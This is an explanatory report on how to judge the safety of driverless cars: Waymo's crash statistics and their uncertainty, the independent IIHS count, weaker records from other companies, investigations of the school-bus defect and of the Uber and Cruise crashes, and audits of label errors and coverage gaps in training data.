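Waymo's most impressive result, its low rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, is based on very few events. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, or about 57 over 271.3 million miles. Its figures imply that it had three, one in the Phoenix area and two in the San Francisco Bay Area.

With such a small number, chance matters. The same fleet could have had one serious crash or six over the same distance with no difference in how well it drives. The exact Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that are compatible with a count of three. At the upper limit, μ, a fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5 percent of the time:

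e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

The solution, μ = 8.77, is the upper limit. At the lower limit, 0.62, a fleet would have three or more crashes only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by the expected number of crashes, 57, gives 1 to 15 percent, so Waymo had between 85 and 99 percent fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, with 95 percent confidence.

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the count or the benchmark. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it listed an alleged serious or fatal injury in its initial report to NHTSA and a police report confirms that injury. It lists the crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Waymo's count would therefore omit an injury that first seemed moderate but that police later recorded as serious, while the human benchmark would include it.

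The delay in obtaining police reports may make the latest results look better than they are. Waymo (2026) announced a 92 percent reduction in serious crashes over its first 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) later raised this to 94 percent at 220 million. The reduction has grown because the number of serious crashes seems to have stayed at three. According to Waymo, its cars had 35 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark through December 2025, which also implies three. About 100 million more miles have added none to the count, while human drivers would have had about 20 more over that distance. Some crashes may be missing from Waymo's count because their police reports are not yet available. But even if the true total were nine, the reduction would be 84 percent, so missing crashes are unlikely to reverse the result.

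### An independent count by IIHS

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used Waymo's mileage figures but judged the crashes independently. The study removed robotaxi crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, whereas Waymo's method adds the crashes that human drivers don't report.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, filed by all operators of Level 4 vehicles. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with a human driving, and those that weren't real crashes, such as when a parking gate arm hit the car. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete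 to judge, which left 736.

For each of the 736 crashes, the three researchers considered whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. All three took part in the coding and accepted an answer when two of them agreed. They always counted a crash as reportable if it set off an airbag. To be cautious, they also kept the "maybe" cases, which made up about half of the 159 reportable crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of the 159, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver.

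This method is subjective, but the researchers could partly check it against federal records, which mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes they judged reportable, 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of the rest. Their judgments therefore partly matched what police knew about, but the true number of reported crashes may be lower than 64.

| Area, 2021–2024 | Driverless Waymo miles | Reportable crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
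|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes fell by 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The Austin result is too uncertain to be useful because Waymo had only two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. By the same Poisson method, Waymo's true crash rate in Austin could be from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

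The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes. The benchmark probably explains part of it. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo, which drove mostly in San Francisco itself, with drivers across the urban region, including Oakland and other areas. Their human injury rate for the region is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and adjusting for location probably accounts for much of the rest.

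Comparing Waymo's current San Francisco injury rate with the regional human rate, with the same correction for unreported crashes, gives a reduction of about 64 percent, instead of the 90 percent found with Waymo's location adjustment. The location adjustment suits a downtown taxi fleet better in principle, but it requires good estimates of human mileage in many small areas, which are harder to make than a regional total. The dispute is over the size of the reduction, since both methods show fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

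Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads are usually less severe, but Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no mileage data by speed limit. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, and 81 percent of crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars.

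Waymo's advantage is also much larger in some kinds of crash than in others. According to its safety page, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, but in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169. In front-to-rear crashes, the other car usually runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes with injuries or airbag deployments between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. An ADS can do little to prevent such crashes beyond not braking unnecessarily. The review found a couple of cases where a Waymo may have braked unnecessarily.

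### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. News accounts establish at least three fatal crashes involving its cars with no human driver aboard:

- On January 19, 2025, an SUV ran at high speed into cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. One person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
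- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider or the motorcycle. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes the columnist Brad Templeton, a former Waymo adviser, who wrote that Waymo was "apparently not at fault."
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

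The Dallas crash falls outside the cities and dates that Waymo's safety page covers, so the page's 271.3 million miles include two known fatal crashes. At the 2013 US death rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths 42 percent of the time, so this record is not evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

The national death rate is an imperfect benchmark, though, because it counts a fatal collision between two cars once, while a comparison by vehicle would count it once for each car. In the IIHS study, which counted by vehicle and excluded freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have about six over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer only 6 percent of the time. That begins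 to suggest an improvement, but it misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and a third fatal crash that went unnoticed would raise the chance to 15 percent.

Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious crashes doesn't fill this gap. Both of these fatal crashes should be among Waymo's three serious ones, by its own definition. Judging by the two benchmarks, only about one in ten serious crashes is fatal for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but the serious crashes that remain could plausibly be unusually deadly, because a careful ADS can avoid causing many collisions but can do little when it is waiting at a red light and someone else drives into it at high speed.

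At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in March 2026, a fleet would need about 53 years to drive the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are necessary to show a 20 percent lower death rate. A fleet that halved the death rate would need about a tenth of that distance, or about five years at the same pace. A growing fleet would need less time.

The existing 271 million miles also combine many software versions. Waymo defends this by saying that recent miles dominate, and more than a third of the total does come from the first half of 2026. It also notes, correctly, that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part for a useful comparison. But the published rates are therefore an average of past versions, and a dangerous recent update could take a long time to show up in them.

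### Weaker records from other companies

For years, California's disengagement reports were the best-known public measure of progress in autonomous driving. Companies testing on the state's public roads had to report how far their cars drove and how often the automation was switched off or a test driver took over. Journalists and investors often used miles per disengagement to rank companies, although California's motor vehicle department has said the reports were not meant for this.

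Ranking companies by disengagements is misleading because companies can choose where to test and when their drivers should intervene. A company that tests on busy streets and tells drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than one that tests on quiet roads and lets the car correct its own mistakes. Lin and colleagues add that the reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since adopted rules that require a wider range of safety reports.

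Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system for its customers' cars. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026), the company has said this software is 10 times safer than human drivers, and senators have asked Tesla for proof. Even if the number is right, it measures the software and its human supervisor together, so it is little evidence of how safe the software would be without a driver.

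The mix of roads also affects these figures. Motorhead (2026) notes in a critical newsletter article, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that only 42 percent of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway, up from 36 percent eleven months earlier. Highway driving involves fewer crossings, pedestrians and turns, so a comparison that mixes it with city driving is weak evidence of how safe a taxi is downtown.

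Tesla's robotaxis provide more relevant evidence, but little so far. In July 2026, the company said they had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for serious crashes, an average driver would have a 92 percent chance of driving that far without a serious crash. "Notable" is also vague and could exclude minor crashes.

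Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's records through September, over nearly 2 million miles. Nine happened in August. This count doesn't establish the claim in the article's title that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans. Comparing the 24 crashes with police statistics would first require filtering out the minor ones, as IIHS did. Tesla makes that difficult because, as Understanding AI notes, it redacts almost all the important information from its crash reports, including the description of what happened.

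Motorhead also found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote human was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing its onboard safety monitors in January 2026. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Remote driving differs from remote assistance, in which a person gives the ADS information or advice but the ADS still drives. If remote drivers cover many miles, a fleet's crash rate partly measures how well they drive. Waymo uses remote assistance, and Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

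Waymo is the only major US operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, so crash rates can't be calculated for most other operators. IIHS found 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi business, but without comparable mileage it couldn't say whether that was many or few. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes.

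Federal reporting rules could close much of the US gap. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report the most trivial contacts, which brings the threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA also require monthly mileage by location and stop companies from redacting whole descriptions. They also want it to separate supervised miles from driverless miles, distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, and mark the best record of each crash. They think researchers cannot keep reading every report by hand as the fleets grow.

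### A new city, vehicle or company

All of this evidence comes from cars already operating on public roads without a driver. Waymo decides whether a new version is ready through a separate safety process and uses the crash record afterwards to check that process. A developer preparing to launch has to judge how much a record from elsewhere counts.

A crash record seems to carry over best when the same company enters a similar city. Waymo's airbag crash rate is between 0.23 and 0.32 per million miles in all five areas, although their streets and human drivers differ widely. In the IIHS study, Austin had only half a million driverless miles and two reportable crashes. It now has 21 million miles, and its injury crash rate is 84 percent below Waymo's benchmark. Atlanta, the newest area on the page, has a similar result.

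None of these cities gets much snow, however, and the comparison excludes freeways. Waymo also chose when to enter each city, presumably after deciding that its cars were ready, so the results can't show what would happen if a company expanded too early. Even where the crash rate is low, a fault can go unnoticed, such as the one that led Waymo to recall its software after its cars passed stopped school buses.

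A crash record may also be less informative when the vehicle changes. Since May 2026, Waymo has carried passengers in the Ojai, a new van with different sensors and a new generation of the company's driving system. If the new sensors perform worse in some unusual condition, millions of miles driven with the old ones won't show it. The older record still gives some reason for confidence in Waymo's engineering and testing, but the company has to show separately that the new combination works.

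Waymo's crash record applies least to other companies, which have different learned components, safeguards and launch standards. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the Waymo vehicles they studied and warn that the results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other operators. A company about to launch its first driverless car has no rider-only miles of its own. Its engineers can learn from Waymo's record that such low crash rates are achievable, but not whether their own car will achieve them.

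## Investigations of individual crashes and defects

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit nobody, so the fault did not show up in the company's crash rates. The public learned of it from a news report in Atlanta and from cameras on school buses in Austin.

Two federal agencies in the United States investigate crashes and defects involving autonomous vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects and can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes but can't impose them. The agencies' reports can help a developer work out which part of a system failed and what test might have caught the failure before release.

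### The school-bus defect

Drivers must wait for a stopped school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out, because a passing car may hit a child crossing in front of the bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that a driverless Waymo drove around one in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

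NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, the agency reasoned that the Atlanta car's school bus violation was probably not the first. The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district to review its own video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations by Waymo cars, none of which its bus drivers had reported. The footage covers August 19 to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

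Waymo explained the cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles," including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no known problems around school buses until the August 20 software release, which changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

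The failure therefore arose from the interaction between the new prediction method and the planner. The prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, and a test of its forecasts alone could have shown an improvement. But the planner acted on those forecasts and gave more weight to moving out of the way than to staying in place.

To catch this fault before release, Waymo would have had to run the complete new version through a scenario in which the car waits near a bus for as long as children take to board. The test would also have had to fail any car that moved before the stop arm folded away. Counting collisions would not have exposed the fault, and checking only that the car stopped would have passed many of the faulty cars, because they did stop at first.

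Waymo's filing doesn't explain why its release tests missed the fault. One plausible reason is that engineers who change a prediction method look for problems in prediction, and they hadn't changed the feature that misfired. In a December 3 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for every test, simulation and analysis related to the problem.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected an early case, also on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided on a hotfix (a software change outside the normal release schedule), which Waymo installed between November 5 and 17. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether the company planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus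 Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo reported no collisions related to the defect.

### Violations after the fix

The school district wrote on November 20 that Waymo cars had passed five more buses since the company announced its software update on November 5. Those five incidents are weak evidence of whether the update worked, because they were among the 19 that the district had recorded by November 14, when some cars had not yet received it.

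Later violations are harder to excuse. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24. A short staged test can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a car fails at one stopped bus in a thousand, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100 staged stops without an error.

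NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of the later cases. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo approached a stopped school bus in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

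This incident differs from the defect in the recall. The car stayed stopped until a human agent gave it a wrong answer, so the November fix may have worked as Waymo intended. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the problem. To catch it, Waymo would have had to test the whole service, including how often agents misread a scene from the images they receive, and consider whether one wrong answer should be enough to send the car past a bus. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the agent answered "No" or named a probable cause.

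There had been earlier signs of more than one fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while the district had recorded 19 violations over roughly the same months. Some of the other violations may not have led to a citation that Waymo could trace. But Hafezizadeh said some cars hadn't stopped at all, which is different from stopping and then moving again too early.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came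 After the* (2026).

Most incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed, because the fleet also drove far more miles after it than with the faulty release. That release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles, while the fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. If the incidents were split about evenly between the two periods, the rate per mile fell by at least 80 percent. If nine in ten came after the fix, the rate may not have fallen. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't tell which split is closer to the truth.

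Miles are a poor measure here because school buses run only on school days. A proper rate would divide the violations by the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number in its December letter. In public, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has given only a rough figure, telling a local station that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026).

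The same gap makes it hard to settle whether Waymo should have kept driving near schools. The district asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo refused. The company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers also pass buses illegally often, and Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 cases a year. But comparing them with Waymo's cars requires knowing how many times each group encountered a school bus.

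In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accuses Waymo of putting operations ahead of safety by keeping its cars on the road while the violations continued. Waymo's response to a different defect a few months later strengthens his criticism. After its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found the causes, according to NHTSA's recall report (2026). The recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo could have narrowed its ODD in the same way in Austin, though it would have lost some rides.

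### A child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation.

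The NTSB later watched video from the car and from a school camera, and its preliminary findings give a different account. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo came from the Suburban's side, so that large vehicle probably hid her until she stepped into the road.

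The Waymo was going 17 miles per hour where the limit was 25. A 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 miles per hour, the car would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore likely speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but the car had just turned at an intersection and may still have been accelerating. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include its speed inside the zone.

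The car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour when it hit the girl, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). Waymo presented this as evidence that its system improves safety, and hard braking probably did prevent a worse injury. But she might not have been hurt at all if the car had approached slightly slower. Over a given distance, the same braking force removes the same amount of kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes 17² − 6², or 253 units, and a car at 15 mph has only 225. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and started braking at the same spot with the same force, it would have stopped just short of her.

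Every component may have worked as designed in this crash. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, which depends on how fast it should have been going before anyone stepped out. Testing how quickly the car brakes for a child wouldn't answer that. A test would have to recreate a school at drop-off time, with a child hidden from view, and judge the car on its approach speed. Someone would first have to decide what speed is slow enough, and the posted limit of 25 mph doesn't determine that. Neither agency has yet published a final conclusion.

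### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system and a human operator behind the wheel.

The SUV's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the NTSB's findings. A car at 40 miles per hour can stop in about half that time. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software disregarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. Without a continuous track of her steady movement across the road, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay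 still or continue along the lane she was in.

The NTSB also wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019).

The software identified Herzberg as a bicycle moving into the Uber SUV's path 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's automated driving system was driving. The operator had been looking down toward her phone. The NTSB found that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

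A closed-track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, would very likely have exposed the problem, but Uber's engineers had no requirement that would have led them to run it. The test needed to check whether the car slowed down when the system changed its label for the same person several times. A test of the sensors alone could have produced a pass, because they detected something more than five seconds before the crash.

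The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash that killed Herzberg, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green disputes that ranking, arguing that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after 72 routine trips around the test route and that agencies blame drivers too readily. The dispute matters for how companies should supervise their tests, but less for judging whether the automated driving system could have driven alone, because the same sequence of errors would have killed Herzberg without an operator in the car.

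### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was following a rule for pulling out of traffic, which is sensible after many minor collisions. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software wasn't tracking her as a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

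Engineers could have found the fault in a simulator or with a dummy on a track, but only by continuing the test after the impact. At that point the car had a separate driving task, which was to locate the person before moving again. Testers may be tempted to end the test before this task, because a car that has hit a pedestrian has already failed.

Road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 5 million test miles would have had a 61 percent chance of having no such crash if the rate were one per 10 million miles, and a 95 percent chance if it were one per 100 million.

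### What case reports can and cannot show

The sensors detected the pedestrian in Tempe and the woman's legs in San Francisco, and the cars in the school-bus recall had already begun to yield to the buses. The failures came later, in how the software tracked a person, classified a collision or weighed one rule against another. A developer could have had excellent detection scores and still released any of these faults. Crash rates would not have identified them either, because a rate counts outcomes without recording the steps that led to them.

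A well-described case is also useful to companies that had no part in it, and is some of the best test material available to those that haven't yet launched. Any developer can now stage a pedestrian with a bicycle in the middle of a block, or continue a simulation after a person ends up under the car, and repeat the test for every new software version without waiting for the same event on the road.

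Engineers risk repairing only the mechanism described in the report and leaving related ones unfixed. Waymo designed its fix for cars that moved off to clear the way for a bus, not for an agent in Michigan who misjudged whether a bus had its signals on, although the children at the roadside faced the same hazard in both cases.

Case reports can't show how often a failure happens. For the school buses, even the number of violations differs by source. The Austin district had counted 19 by mid-November 2025 and 24 by mid-January, Waymo tied 12 citations to the defect, and NHTSA's summary a year later lists eight citations from the district. Bot Mutiny couldn't explain the difference. All these numbers also depend on where someone was watching. Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its buses the year before. In a city without them, the same cars could have passed just as many buses without any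 violations being recorded.

Investigators depend on the companies for much of their evidence. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about a crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission. Investigators who relied on those reports would have learned that the car hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, but would have missed the dragging, which was the more important failure.

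Finally, these investigations produce evidence late. The NTSB published its findings on Tempe about 20 months after Herzberg's death, and by then Uber had changed its software extensively. Waymo found the school-bus fault within weeks, but its fleet was so large that the faulty version had already driven millions of miles. In each case, the missing test looks obvious only because the report describes the exact situation to stage. Before the release, nobody had singled out that situation for testing from the countless combinations of streets, people and software states.

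## Audits of training data and of requirements for learned components

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault partly to a design decision about priority vehicles because its engineers had made that decision explicitly. Developers don't make such decisions one by one for a learned component like pedestrian detection, so an auditor who wants to know what they required of it has to examine the images and labels they trained it on.

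A label is usually a rectangle around an object, called a bounding box, with a name such as "pedestrian." Training adjusts the network so that its predicted boxes match the labeled ones, and treats everything outside the labeled boxes as background. If a labeler overlooks a pedestrian half hidden by a van, training makes the network less likely to detect that person. The same oversight in the test set distorts the score, because detecting the pedestrian counts as a false alarm and missing the pedestrian is not counted as an error.

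An auditor would have to establish at least five things about the dataset:

- Accuracy: the labels match what is in the images.
- Completeness: the images include every condition in the ODD, even uncommon ones such as a wheelchair user at night.
- Representativeness: the conditions appear in proportions that suit the dataset's purpose.
- Independence: the test images differ enough from the training images that a network can't score well from memory.
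- Traceability: the developer knows where each image came from, who labeled it under which instructions, and which versions of the network trained on it.

The main industry document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety-related AI in production road vehicles other than mopeds. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a review by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists the standard's nine dataset properties: the five above plus correctness, integrity, temporality and verifiability. Developers are supposed to derive data requirements from the ODD and the component's safety requirements, analyze what could go wrong at each stage of building the dataset, check the result, and keep the dataset up to date after launch. Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level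 guidance, so developers still have to decide, for example, how many examples of pedestrians at night a dataset needs.

### Missing labels and the cost of finding them

Two widely used driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, leave many visible objects unlabeled. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts count the visible objects in samples from both. Labels were missing for 41.5 percent of the objects in the KITTI sample and 11.1 percent in the Cityscapes sample. The KITTI figure exaggerates the problem because the dataset's creators deliberately left objects unlabeled in regions they marked "don't care". A stricter count included only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators largely agreed on. By that count, the missing labels amounted to 2.4 percent of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6 percent in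 Cityscapes.

Pedestrian labels seem to be worse than average. An earlier study of KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 18 percent of the dataset's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. In a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, a manual search described in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) found errors, including unlabeled vehicles, in 32 of 46 driving scenes.

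When Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors against their improved labels, the scores changed but their ranking stayed largely the same. A flawed dataset can therefore still help a developer choose the better of two networks. It provides much weaker support for an absolute claim, such as that a network misses fewer than 2 percent of pedestrians, because the errors in the labels may be larger than that.

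Better labels take a lot of labor. In the 2025 study, drawing one box took an average of 44 seconds. The most careful procedure combined boxes from several people and then collected about 48 answers on whether each box really held a pedestrian. Drawing took 104 seconds per box and checking took 125, for a total of nearly four minutes. At that rate, the study's 3,078 boxes would take about 195 hours, and they cover only the pedestrians in 7,481 images. A million boxes would take one person more than 30 working years. The 2026 relabeling had at least 11 people judge each object and still missed 11.6 percent of the visible objects in KITTI and 3.8 percent in Cityscapes.

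Software can narrow the search for labeling errors by running a trained detector over the images and showing people only the places where the detector disagrees with the labels. The best methods that Penquitt and colleagues tried still missed up to 66 percent of the errors. One likely reason is that when the labeler and the detector both overlook an object, there is no disagreement to flag.

Many developers now let a large model write the first draft of the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues report that this can cut the manual work of outlining objects by 33 to 36 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. But the remaining errors are unpredictable, so people are slow to find them. They may also be more systematic than human errors. For example, a model may miss the same kind of pedestrian every time, and the network trained on its labels may learn to do the same. Human review won't necessarily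 catch this, because people tend to accept a suggested answer when they are unsure. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues found clear evidence of this bias in some sets of everyday photographs, but it was weak or absent in the driving dataset KITTI.

### Every pair of conditions, but not the triple

Accurate labels don't help with situations missing from the dataset. Suppose a developer describes every scene by ten attributes, such as light, weather, road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, and gives each attribute five possible values. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and no fleet will record them all. The developer might settle for covering every pair of values from different attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Ten attributes also form 120 triples, each with 125 combinations, so covering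 every triple of values means covering 15,000.

Pairs are easy to cover because every image contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images can include all 1,125. Each image contains only 120 of the 15,000 triples, so fifty images can include at most 6,000. A dataset that covers every pair could therefore be missing 60 percent of the triples.

One of the missing triples might be a pedestrian in a pale coat on a wet road under a low sun. The dataset contains every pair of these conditions, and the network handles each pair. When all three occur together, glare from the road washes out the coat, and the network doesn't detect the pedestrian, so the car doesn't brake. An audit that checked only for pairs would have missed this gap.

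Measuring how the network handles a triple also takes more than one image. By the factor of three from the mileage calculations, showing a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 images without a miss. Doing that for every triple would take at least 37,500 perfectly balanced images. A simulator could produce them, but scenes on real roads are far from balanced. If each of three values occurs independently in one scene out of 50, all three occur together in one out of 125,000. The checklist also covers only attributes that somebody thought to list, so no count will show whether the data includes a person carrying a mattress unless "carried objects" is one of the ten.

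### Test images that the network has already seen

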